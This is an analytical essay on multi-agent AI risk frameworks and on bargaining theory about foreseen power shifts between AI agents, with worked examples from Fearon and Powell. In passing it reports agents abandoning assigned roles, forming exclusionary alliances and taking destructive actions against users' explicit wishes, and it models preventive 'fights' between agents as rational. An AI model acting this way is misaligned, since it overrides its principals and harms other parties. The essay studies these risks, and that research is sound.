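# How multi-agent AI risk frameworks treat changes in relative capability

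## Relative capability and how it can change during an interaction

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Such agents already negotiate purchases, repair code and trade assets, and they increasingly deal with other agents. A multi-agent risk framework systematically describes what can go wrong when agents interact. For example, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they ought to compete). It also lists seven risk factors behind these failures, including private information and weak commitments.

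Frameworks usually compare agents' strengths at one moment, but an agent can grow stronger or weaker while a deal is still in effect. Understanding why that might matter requires a few concepts, mostly from economics and the study of war between states.

### Capability, power and commitment

*Capability* is what an agent can do, given its skills, tools and resources. Its components can change independently. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) lists the intelligence of the underlying model, speed, reliability, the use of outside tools, and disposition, and treats the number of agents a user can run as a further advantage. Disposition fits the list less well, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service.

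Differences in capability can be mundane. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let the company's Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Two of the four runs randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

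*Relative power* is how well an agent would do against another if cooperation between them broke down. Skill at tasks, or even at bargaining, is only a rough guide to it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* equates power with the chance of winning a conflict, and notes that there is no obvious way to convert a multiple-choice test score into that chance. A *power shift* is a change in relative power between stages of an interaction. The agent that gains relative power is the *rising agent*, and the other is the *declining agent*, which need not have become worse at anything.

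An agent's *outside option* is what it gets if it leaves or breaks an agreement. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes this from what the agent would have had if the two parties had never met. The outside option can be lower, because a partner that can damage the weaker side, or outbid it for land and energy, may leave it with less than it had at the start.

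*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself now to a later course of action. It matters most when one side has to give something up first. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of bargaining between language-model agents, describes the usual case, in which one agent gives something up early and benefits only later. In between, its partner can hold out for better terms. One remedy is a contract that both sides can inspect and sign. Without a remedy, there may be a *commitment problem*, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them cannot trust the other to keep it later. The same vocabulary includes *preventive attacks*, which an agent makes because it expects to be weaker later, and *pre-emptive attacks*, which it makes because it expects the other side to attack very soon.

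Words such as "prefers" and "expects" come from writing about people, firms and states. Mohseni uses them to describe what AI systems reliably do, without making claims about the systems' inner states. This section uses them the same way.

### Why more capability need not mean equally more power

In Mohseni's model, an AI and a human population divide a stock of resources, and the AI is fully productive only while the humans receive enough to keep working. Suppose the AI would produce 100 units of whatever it aims at with all the resources and full human cooperation, and 40 units alone. It then gains from cooperating as long as it gives up less than 60% of the resources. If its capability doubles, the two outputs become 200 and 80, but the ceiling is still 60% because both have grown in proportion. The AI compares κ(1 − *x*) with κθ, where κ is its capability, *x* the share it gives away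 and θ its independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without the humans. Since κ appears on both sides, it cancels. To hold out for a larger share, the AI would have to become more independent, for instance by learning to do the humans' work.

Capability does matter when the humans can inflict damage if the deal collapses. Suppose that damage is worth 20 units. The AI's outside option falls from 40 to 20 out of a possible 100, so it would now concede up to 80%. After the doubling, the same damage lowers its outside option from 80 to 60 out of a possible 200, so it would concede only up to 70%. A threat of fixed size therefore raises this ceiling less when the AI is more productive. Mohseni also expects independence to rise with capability, but this is an assumption, not a result of the model.

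Bargaining experiments also separate the two, although they measure shares of a surplus and involve no fight. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The most capable models secured 98.9% of the attainable joint surplus before any deduction for delay, against 91.0% for the least capable tier. Within one family, the stronger model also took a larger share of the surplus. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold across families, where Alibaba's highly capable flagship kept only 27% as a seller. *Project Deal* compared two models from the same family, so its result is consistent with the within-family result here.

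### Three sources of change

A purchasing agent for a small chain of cafés might deal with a coffee supplier's sales agent over a year. The purchasing agent's capability could change in three ways during that time.

An agent negotiating a price could improve itself by writing notes after each round on which arguments brought the price down, then reading them before the next round. The best-documented cases come from programming. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an agent's use of its own experience to update its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), its architecture or its model parameters, provided that it reuses the update and later performs better. Live-SWE-agent writes itself new tools while it is still repairing a program, and its success rate on a standard set of real software bugs rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. Another system,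 DGM, rewrites its own source code over many generations and went from 20% to 50% on a subset of the same bugs. The two systems used different models and budgets, so these figures give a rough range of gains but can't be used to rank the systems.

Gains from self-improvement often fail to carry over fully to new tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 36 skills, meaning reusable instructions or code, that agents had written with six methods on six benchmarks. Of these, 21 improved performance on the practice tasks, but only five of those kept the whole gain on new tasks, while thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. In one run, an agent changed the rule "create a summary file when one is required" to always create one; its practice score rose by 5 points and its score on new tasks fell by 5. An agent that has practised extensively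 may therefore overestimate how much its capability has increased.

The second source is *acquired resources*, such as money, computing time, data, access to tools, and more copies of the agent. The café chain might pay for more tokens, the fragments of text that providers use to meter a model's work, so that its agent can compare more suppliers before it answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual token budget. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, hard mathematics and command-line work, and much less on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually got further with a large budget than older ones, so giving two agents the same extra budget can widen the gap between them.

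The effect of a bigger budget also depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost-aware evaluation of security agents, a bigger budget raised success on hacking challenges but did not meaningfully improve defensive investigations, where agents often spent the extra money on further database searches after they had already missed the decisive clue. If that holds more widely, giving an attacker and a defender the same additional budget would favour the attacker. Sharp and colleagues also cite evidence that the returns from adding more copies of an agent may fall off sharply when the copies are much alike.

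Finally, an *update* is a change from outside, such as a new model version, new tools or new permissions. For example, the company that hosts the purchasing agent's model might replace it overnight, halfway through the contract talks. Updates can also do harm. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), a test of agents whose supplied tools and skills keep changing, found mild losses on earlier tasks as the library of skills grew, and considerably larger losses when the tools changed. A broad library of skills could also interfere with the agents' own efforts to improve, so the sources of change are not independent. An update doesn't necessarily shift relative power, because if the coffee supplier's agent runs on the same model, both sides become stronger.

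| | Self-improvement | Acquired resources | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The agent, within limits its owner sets | The owner or a seller; sometimes the other party, if the deal itself supplies the resource | The developer or host; for permissions, often the owner |
| Speed and size | From minutes to many tasks; anywhere from harmful to large | Quick once the resource arrives; size depends on model and task | All at once; up, down or neutral |
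| Can the other party see it coming? | Rarely, if notes and tools are private | The purchase perhaps, its effect less so | Often for an announced model, seldom for a private permission |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Easily for a note, with difficulty for retrained parameters | A supplier can cut off computing time, but work already done with it remains | The developer can; users of a hosted model often cannot |

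Foresight is the hardest of these to judge from outside. In *Project Deal*, 28 people had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker in the other, and 11 of them ranked the weaker model's results higher. Published test scores are also an unreliable warning, since McFadyen and colleagues found that tests at a fixed budget can increasingly understate what newer models do with a large budget. On reversal, Zhou and colleagues observe that the deeper a change goes, from notes to architecture to parameters, the more decisions it affects and the harder it is to trace or undo. Sharp and colleagues note that customers who access a model through its provider may have limited control over when it is updated.

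### Bargaining with fixed power

The effect of relative power on a deal is easiest to see when relative power is fixed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out the standard model for states, and Goldstein applies it to AI systems and humanity. Here the parties are two AI agents, and a "fight" is any damaging contest that follows when cooperation ends, such as a cyberattack or a lawsuit between their owners.

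The agents have 100 to divide. If they fight, the winner takes everything, the first agent wins with a chance of 60%, and fighting costs each side 10. On average a fight is then worth:

- to the first agent, 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50;
- to the second agent, 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

The first agent prefers any split that gives it more than 50 to a fight. The second prefers any split that leaves it more than 30, so the first agent must get less than 70. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the first agent between 50 and 70, and this interval is the *bargaining range*. Its width, 20, is the amount the fight would have destroyed. In Fearon's notation, with the prize set at 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is the first side's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of fighting.

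Relative power does not determine where in the range the agents end up. In a version of the model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps everything saved by avoiding a fight. The first agent gets 50 if the second makes the offer and 70 if it makes the offer itself, even though the odds in a fight are the same in both cases.

Besides assuming that fighting causes losses, Fearon's result requires that the prize be divisible, or that one side be able to compensate the other with something else. Neither side can be risk-seeking, and the two must roughly agree on the odds. If the second agent wrongly puts its own chance at 70%, it values a fight at 60 while the first still values it at 50, so no division of a prize worth 100 satisfies both. Goldstein applies the model only to parties of broadly comparable strength, because a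 vastly stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

The range of 50 to 70 assumes that the first agent's chance of winning stays at 60%. If it rises to 85%, the same calculation gives a range of 75 to 95, and no split from the old range would satisfy the first agent. The calculation doesn't account for a later round with different odds, or for a commitment problem between agents who expect one.

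That suggests four questions to put to any framework for multi-agent risk.

1. Does it record differences in capability? If it treats all agents as equals, it has no way to describe who could insist on better terms.
2. Can those differences change while the agents are still dealing with each other? In the fixed-power model they cannot.
3. Do the agents foresee the change? An overnight update that neither side expected cannot have influenced what they agreed the day before.
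4. Does foresight alter what they do now? The coffee supplier's agent, if it expects the café chain's agent to improve, might press for a longer contract today or refuse to sign one at all.

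## What current risk frameworks say about agents that change in strength

Risk frameworks vary in whether they treat agents' relative capability as fixed. Some describe agents that learn from one another, gain resources or receive updates while still interacting. They contain much less about whether an agent expects such a change, and whether that expectation affects what it does beforehand.

An agent's capability differs from its *strategy*, which is what it chooses to do with that capability. A purchasing agent that starts opening with lower offers has changed its strategy, since it could have made those offers all along. If its owner connects it to a database of competitors' prices, its capability has grown. Writers who call agents "adaptive" often mean that their strategies change, so a framework can include many learning agents and still treat their relative capability as fixed.

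### Agendas before 2025

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) grouped research problems by what agents need in order to cooperate: understanding of one another, communication, commitment, and institutions such as shared rules. An agent could gain or lose any of these, but the paper was not organised around a widening gap between two particular agents.

Clifton's research agenda from the same year, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer. It lists self-modification among the features of machine intelligence that change how multiple agents interact. An agent could use this ability to become stronger than its partner expected when they made an agreement, but it could also make itself unable to break a promise. Hammond and colleagues write that Clifton's priority was to set out promising research directions rather than to explain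 the underlying risks.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were united, and whether they acted deliberately. The scheme includes harm from unforeseen interactions among many AI systems, but determining who was responsible does not particularly require knowing how the systems' relative capabilities were changing.

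### Seven risk factors and a footnote

Hammond and colleagues offer the fullest of these frameworks, and the one that comes nearest to an account of agents that foresee a power shift. Of their three failure modes, conflict is broader than its name suggests. It covers any outcome, among agents whose goals partly overlap, that the agents could have improved for at least one of them without making another worse off. An overfished lake therefore counts as well as a war. The seven risk factors are the mechanisms that lead to these failures:

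- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others don't;
- network effects, where a small change spreads through many connected agents;
- selection pressures, from training and from users' choices, which favour some kinds of behaviour over others;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to each other fall into feedback loops;
- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has;
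- multi-agent security, which covers attacks that become possible when many agents interact.

The answer to the first of the four questions, whether the framework records differences in capability, is clearly yes. In a passage on "agentic inequality", Hammond and colleagues warn that stronger or more numerous agents might out-negotiate, persuade or exploit weaker ones in ways that regulation would struggle to catch. They expect the problem to grow if users can buy better performance by paying for more computation when they use an agent. They add that the power to make credible commitments could itself favour the more capable side. Elsewhere they note that a gap in model size may make it easier for one model to deceive another. The passage on inequality, though, describes advantages that become entrenched in society over time, rather than during a particular deal.

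Risk frameworks also cover changes in strength during an interaction, most plainly in their discussion of selection pressures. When two agents repeatedly exploit each other's weaknesses, each has to fix its own and develops new skills in the process. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, because each agent in effect sets the other's training tasks. Developers have used it deliberately, for example to improve the Go program AlphaGo by having it play against itself. It can also produce unplanned skills. In one experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek learned sophisticated tool use, and in another, an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

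This is a change in capability caused by the interaction itself. But Hammond and colleagues worry about the level the agents reach, and they do not track which agent is ahead. If both improve at the same pace, their relative power does not change. Much of the same discussion is about dispositions rather than capability. They report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which later generations of agents inherited the strategies that had done well in a social dilemma. Groups of Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 groups began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%, although all the models started with similar capabilities.

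The discussion of destabilising dynamics is more mathematical and treats a group of agents as a system of equations that describe how certain quantities change over time. If the agents cannot learn, those quantities are their actions and the state of their surroundings, and each agent's strategy is fixed. If they can learn, their strategies also change, while the learning algorithm and its settings, such as how much weight each new experience gets, are fixed.

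Systems of learning agents can behave badly even when every part of them is sound. Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each action is, reliably finds the best policy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone. When several agents with partly conflicting goals use it, their behavior can cycle without settling. Changing one setting, the rate at which agents try untested actions, can abruptly alter which outcomes are stable. One could model a power shift by letting one agent's settings improve halfway through. However, the agents in these examples learn only from what has already happened to them, so they would not change their behavior in anticipation of the shift.

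One exception is *opponent shaping*, which Hammond and colleagues mention among the remedies for conflict. An agent using this method considers how its own moves will affect the other agent's learning. It might accept a worse result now to teach the other to cooperate later. The agent is anticipating a change in the other's strategy, though, not in its strength. Hammond and colleagues add that the method has so far worked only with fairly simple learning agents, with no real transfer to language-model agents.

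Hammond and colleagues also suggest that regulators might control updates. For the most important systems, rules could require developers to synchronise or stagger their model updates, and could limit the size and frequency of learning updates. Regulators could also enforce pauses, or require a return to earlier strategies if the system's behaviour passes some threshold. These proposals are sensible ways to prevent instability, but they would also affect relative power, which Hammond and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose a café chain's purchasing agent is updated in March and its supplier's agent has to wait until June. The chain has a new advantage for three months, and if the timetable is public, the supplier knows about it in February. Synchronised updates would avoid the gap if both agents gained equally, but would expose both to the same faults on the same day.

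The only complete example of a foreseen power shift is in the material on commitment. Hammond and colleagues cite Fearon and Powell for the point that, when the stakes are high, pressure to defect can make trust hard to establish and may lead to conflict. In a footnote, they illustrate this with the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was a major cause of the First World War. They add that war might have been avoidable if Russia could have credibly committed not to expand its influence.

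The answer to all four questions is yes in this case. The two sides differ in strength, the difference is changing, and the declining side sees the change and acts sooner because of it. But the parties are states, and Hammond and colleagues present the case as a "non-AI example". The main text gives other reasons why people and agents might distrust an AI agent. It can deceive, it can hide what it is doing, and its owner can easily create or delete it. Hammond and colleagues do not discuss which AI agents might be in Germany's position, or how large or how fast a shift would have to be.

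Several other passages supply parts of such an account:

- An agent may learn a particular opponent's weaknesses over repeated dealings, which shifts relative power without any gain in general ability.
- Offensive hacking skills may improve without a matching improvement in defence, which would make coercion cheaper.
- A group of agents may become able to improve itself even though no member can do so alone. Hammond and colleagues call this idea more speculative.
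- Agents might learn to renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. That would help two agents who are both surprised by a change. It may not reassure a declining agent, whose worry is that its partner will come back later and ask for better terms.

Hammond and colleagues expect the factors to combine. In their example, an information asymmetry starts a conflict, destabilising dynamics make it escalate, and a lack of trust prevents the parties from resolving it. They never connect their passages on updates, inequality and commitment, which would all be needed to explain a conflict that starts because both sides know one of them will soon be stronger.

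The omission could affect practical advice. Hammond and colleagues list caring more about future rewards among the dispositions that might make agents more cooperative, and it has helped in experiments on social dilemmas. But an agent that expects to decline may have most of its losses in the future, so the same disposition could make it more eager to act early. Hammond and colleagues do describe their categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and a taxonomy can be useful without explaining everything it lists.

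### Frameworks with a narrower scope

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built simulations of 15 risks, among them tacit price-fixing, deference to authority and the gradual distortion of messages as agents pass them on. Their formal model starts with a fixed set of agents. Each has a fixed set of possible actions, a goal, and a policy that selects actions in the light of what the agent has seen so far. After each episode the agents enter an "adaptation" phase, in which they revise their policies through experience or further training:

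π<sub>i</sub><sup>(k+1)</sup> ← Update(π<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup>, experience from episode *k*)

Here π<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> is agent *i*'s policy in episode *k*. The policy changes from one episode to the next, but the set of actions open to the agent does not. The model as written therefore can't directly describe an update that gives an agent a new tool, because the tool would enlarge that set. Relative power can still change in this framework, since a better policy can make an agent more effective and the model's description of the world can include a budget that rises or falls. But the model has no separate quantity for relative power.

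One of the simulations includes a shift in resources halfway through. Three agents, A, B and C, queue for a single graphics processor, and each has to finish a six-hour job and then a four-hour job. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 an hour, and the next 24 cost $150 an hour. Each agent starts with $180, exactly enough for the six-hour job at the lower price, and receives $500 when it completes that job. An agent that has just completed a job may move one other agent to the front of the queue as it goes to the back.

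If nobody used this power, the three six-hour jobs would take up 18 of the 20 cheap hours. The remaining two hours are too few for a four-hour job. At the high price that job would cost $600, and each agent would have only $500, so none of them would finish. If A and C promote each other, they can work in the order A, C, A, C, which uses exactly the 20 cheap hours, and both finish. B still has its original $180, and its first job would now cost $900.

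Huang and colleagues found this pattern when promotions were free. In four of six trials, A used its power after its first job, and it never chose B, which was already next in line. In one log, A described the move as "Creating an ally". When each promotion cost $80, the alliance was brief and fewer runs ended with one agent shut out.

Six trials are very few, but the set-up is instructive. The $500 is an acquired resource in the sense used earlier, and it arrives while the agents are still competing. The payment is part of the rules, so an agent could in principle plan for it. But B can't influence the queue until it has completed a job, so even a perfect forecast would have helped it little. Huang and colleagues varied the availability and price of promotions but did not compare an expected payment with a surprise one, so we can't tell from the simulation whether foresight made any difference.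 Their table places this risk in the phase where agents negotiate over resources and leaves the adaptation phase blank.

Another of their simulations compares models of different capability. A packing agent in a warehouse loses points while it waits for a slower picking agent, and nothing prevents it from doing the picker's job. Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned its assigned role in nine of ten runs, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini never did. Replacing one model with the other halfway through a shift would probably upset the division of labour even if the assigned roles stayed the same, but no run tested this.

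Catalogues of risk give less help, partly because their categories are so broad. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, only 7% of which (about five) cover multi-agent risks. It codes each risk by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. If a system is already in use, an update in the middle of a negotiation and one a year before it would both count as "after deployment". The repository also covers the concentration of power among those who own AI systems, but that is a difference between people and organisations more than between agents in a deal.

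Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 tests of agent safety in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They put collusion, cascading failures and other multi-agent risks in one category. They put an agent's acquisition of money or computing power beyond its intended scope in another, which covers the loss of human control. Placing it there makes sense if the main worry is whether people can still stop the agent. But an agent that gains resources this way may also alarm another agent it is negotiating with, and a reader who looks at only one category could miss this.

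*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide written for the Gradient Institute in Australia, deliberately covers only agents that operate within a single organisation, which controls how they are configured and deployed. It describes six failure modes: errors can cascade from agent to agent, messages can go astray, agents built on similar models can fail together, agents can reinforce each other's mistakes, an agent can make wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants, and an agent can pursue its own goal at the group's expense. Wrong assumptions are an obvious danger after an agent is updated, because the others may keep treating it as the old version. The guide does not cover adversarial settings or open markets, where a declining agent would be most at risk.

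The table applies the four questions to these five works.

| | Differences in capability? | Change during dealings? | Do agents foresee it? | Does foresight alter conduct now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through co-adaptation, learning and updates | Changes of strategy, in opponent shaping; changes of power, in a footnote about states | In the same two places |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, in information, funds and models | Policies between episodes; funds within one simulation | Possible in that simulation, but not varied | Not measured |
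| Reid and colleagues | Yes, as specialised agents | The organisation controls configuration | Wrong assumptions about other agents are a failure mode | Rival organisations are out of scope |
| Slattery and colleagues | Between owners of AI; no causal code for agents | Coded only as before or after deployment | No causal code | No causal code |
| Li and colleagues | Compares the safety of twelve models | Resource acquisition, in a separate category | Not in the multi-agent category | Not in the multi-agent category |

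The claim that most frameworks hold relative capability fixed is therefore too strong for this group. Two of the five describe agents whose position changes during an interaction, and a catalogue with no code for relative capability does not really hold it fixed. The comparison supports a narrower criticism about how the frameworks treat expectations. Only Hammond and colleagues present a case in which one side acts early because it expects to become weaker, and that case involves Germany rather than AI agents.

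### When a snapshot is enough

One good reason to assess agents as they are at one moment is simplicity. A full model of agents that all learn from each other may predict very little, since theoretical work that Hammond and colleagues cite finds that chaotic behaviour can become the norm as the number of learning agents grows. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences lead to very different outcomes. A simple test of how two agents behave today might well be more informative than an elaborate forecast.

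An assessor can also measure a snapshot, because the agents already exist and can be run through the same simulation many times with one condition changed at a time, as Huang and colleagues did. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, giving agents more power to do damage only as evidence about them accumulates. Even such tests would improve on common practice, because developers still tended to test their systems in isolation when Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025.

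Measurement is not straightforward, however. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them alike. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The benchmarks covered different risks and ranked models on safety, not strength, so this doesn't show that relative power can't be measured. It does suggest that an assessor who relies on a single benchmark may get an answer that depends on which one they chose.

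The best argument for the snapshot is that it can be repeated. If a company runs ten agents and updates one, it can test the new version with the other nine and release it only if the results are acceptable. Repeating this for each update tracks the agents as they change. This is probably adequate for a company that controls every agent, knows of every update, and can impose a settlement when two of its agents disagree. Reid and colleagues assume similar conditions, under which a theory of foreseen power shifts would add little.

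The defence weakens when the agents have different owners. The café chain can test its own purchasing agent after each update, but it may not learn that the supplier's agent has acquired a new tool. Reid and colleagues leave business partnerships and competitive markets to future work. Even within one company, control may be incomplete if the company rents a model that the provider can replace. A new test can show what terms the updated agent would accept today, but not whether it will keep the terms its predecessor accepted last month.

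Agents can also change between assessments without any update. Li and colleagues describe how, when a long task fills an agent's working memory, the software around the agent summarises earlier material to make room, and the summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They report real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' explicit wishes. They also cite a study in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once the text in memory passed 100,000 tokens. These are changes in behaviour more than in strength, but a company that tests its agents only after updates would miss them. It would also miss a useful trick that an agent had written into its own notes. More frequent tests would help catch both.

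Assessing agents before and after a change in strength would not capture the effects of expecting that change. In the earlier example of two agents with 100 to divide, the bargaining range for the first agent's share moved from 50–70 to 75–95 when that agent grew stronger. Suppose an update caused this and both agents expected it. Each range is 20 wide, so an assessor who examines the agents before and after the update finds the same room for a deal both times and no sign of new danger. But the second agent can predict that its share under any such deal will fall from at least 30 to at most 25. If it acts on that prediction, it will do so before the update, when the latest assessment still shows plenty of room for agreement.

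## Bargaining theory when one side expects to grow stronger

An agent that expects to lose strength has a reason to act early, but that reason may be too weak to matter. The two agents could agree to give the declining one a larger share now and a smaller one later, avoiding the losses of a fight. Fearon showed when such a deal fails, even between states that know everything about each other's strength and aims. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, then found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and party politics.

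### A three-round example

Two agents have 100 units to divide in each of three rounds. In any round, either agent can fight instead. The winner takes all 100 units in that round and every later one, and each side takes a one-time loss of 10 units from the fight. Both agents know these numbers and value later rounds as highly as the present one.

The declining agent has a 60% chance of winning a fight today. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 to it and 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 to the rising agent. Since a fight wastes 20, both agents would prefer some peaceful deals to fighting. If the declining agent took 60 in every round and the rising agent took 40, they would end up with 180 and 120.

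Now suppose the rising agent will receive an update before the second round that will cut the declining agent's chance of winning a fight from 60% to 30%. In the second round, the deal entitles the rising agent to 40 twice, or 80 in all, but a fight would bring it 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130, so it will insist on new terms. The declining agent can't demand much, because a fight is now worth only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to it. If the rising agent makes the offers from then on, it will leave the declining agent 50 and keep 150.

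The declining agent can foresee all this in the first round. Fighting now is worth 170 to it. Waiting is worth at most 150, even if the rising agent gives up all 100 in the first round, because the later rounds add only 50. The declining agent therefore fights, and on average it gets 170 and the rising agent gets 110, instead of 180 and 120.

A slower decline can save the deal. The table assumes throughout that the rising agent makes the later offers.

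| Declining agent's chance in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Fighting now is worth | Later rounds are worth | Needed from round 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 170 | 110 | 60 | Peace |
| 60%, 45%, 30% | 170 | 80 | 90 | Peace |
| 60%, 30%, 30% | 170 | 50 | 120 | Fight |
| 60%, 25%, 25% | 170 | 40 | 130 | Fight |

The declining agent ends at 30% in both the second and third rows. In the second row, its bargaining position is still fairly strong in the middle round, so the rising agent has to give it better terms in that round, and the first round is large enough to make up the rest.

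Fearon stresses that the declining agent in this example fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. It doesn't need to think badly of its partner either, since even a rising agent with ordinary aims would ask for more once it could get more. He adds that the declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight in the second round rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would not need to fight in the first.

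Making the fight more expensive does surprisingly little here. If it cost each side 30 instead of 10, fighting now would be worth 150 to the declining agent and the later rounds 30, so it would still need 120. The cost lowers the value of fighting today, but it also lowers what the rising agent has to leave on the table tomorrow. Fearon's own model, which has endless rounds each worth 1, gives nearly the same result. There the declining side attacks if

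δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>,

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining side's cost of fighting, and δ is the weight that both sides put on the next round compared with this one. When δ is close to 1 the right-hand side almost vanishes. Even if a fight costs as much as one whole round and δ is 0.9, a rise from 40% to 46% in the rising side's chance is enough.

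### Powell's condition

These results depend on who makes the later offers. In the third row of the table, any later split that gives the declining agent between 50 and 70 would be better for both than a fight in the second round. If that agent could count on 70, it would need exactly 100 from the first round and would have no reason to fight. Powell therefore looked for a condition under which bargaining must fail no matter how the two sides share the later savings.

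Let B be the value of the current round and all later ones in an infinite series where each round is worth 1. Let M<sub>1</sub>(t) be what the rising side can secure at time t, by fighting if necessary, and M<sub>2</sub>(t) what the declining side can secure.

1. In the present round, the rising side can hand over at most everything, which is 1.
2. For the future, it can credibly promise at most δ[B − M<sub>1</sub>(t+1)]. If it promised more, it would have to accept less than it could get by fighting in the next round.
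3. The declining side therefore fights if M<sub>2</sub>(t) > 1 + δ[B − M<sub>1</sub>(t+1)].

Since B equals 1 + δB, step 3 simplifies to M<sub>2</sub>(t) + δM<sub>1</sub>(t+1) > B. Subtracting M<sub>1</sub>(t) from both sides gives the usual form:

δM<sub>1</sub>(t+1) − M<sub>1</sub>(t) > B − [M<sub>1</sub>(t) + M<sub>2</sub>(t)].

The left side of the inequality is how much more the rising party can secure in the next round than in this one. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each party receives what it can secure today. Bargaining breaks down when the power shift from one round to the next is larger than what the two parties save by not fighting.

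In simplified form, the declining side's claim is based on today's odds and the rising side's on tomorrow's, so together the claims may exceed the total available. In the three-round example, if the declining side's odds fall to 30%, the claims are 170 and 130, which exactly exhaust the 300 available, so the outcome depends on who makes the offers. If the odds fall to 25%, the rising side's claim grows to 140, the total is 310, and no way of sharing the later rounds can prevent a fight. If they fall only to 45%, the claims total 270, which is less than the amount available.

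Larger losses from fighting help more under this test. If each side loses 30 by fighting and the chance falls to 30%, the claims are 150 and 110, which leaves 40 to spare. Peace is then possible, as long as the rising agent doesn't keep all the later savings.

Powell also shows that the condition never holds in a repeated game whose rules and odds stay the same. Much of the standard theory of cooperation uses such games, so its assumptions can exclude this problem.

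The length of the relationship matters too. With ten rounds instead of three, and the rising agent still making the later offers, a fall from 60% to 55% is enough to cause a fight. Fighting now is worth 590 to the declining agent and the later rounds are worth 485, so it needs 105 in the first round, but the rising agent can give it only 100. The one-off cost of fighting, 10, is too small beside ten rounds to prevent this. If a fight instead destroys a fixed fraction *d* of everything from then on, the surplus from avoiding it grows with the stakes. For very patient sides, Powell's condition then requires the probability of winning to shift by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If fighting destroys a tenth, the shift must exceed about 11 percentage points, and if it destroys a fifth, 25 points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. So it matters whether a fight between two agents would cause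 a single loss, such as legal fees, or permanently reduce what they could earn together.

The argument assumes that the rising agent can't hand over more than the present round holds. In the 30% case, that leaves it 20 short, but its owner could add 20 from savings. The rising agent's side would then give up the 100 from the first round plus the owner's 20 and collect 150 later, finishing with 130 rather than 110. States at war can rarely borrow against future strength, but a company whose agent is about to improve might be able to.

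Powell also applies the condition to any costly step that locks in a share of future benefits. In one of the models he reviews, a political party that seldom wins elections takes office and surrounds its policies with rigid procedures, which make the policies worse but also hard for the next government to repeal. Powell thinks the direct evidence for the mechanism is strongest in legislatures, where a party can lose most of its power in a single election. He had earlier judged shifts caused by different rates of economic growth too small to explain wars in this way, although he admits that such a simple model is hard to match to real numbers.

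### When the agents bargain over power itself

So far the shift in power has come from outside the deal, but the deal itself could also cause it. For example, if two agents divide computing time and each can use its share to improve itself, an agent that concedes some of its share today will be weaker relative to the other tomorrow.

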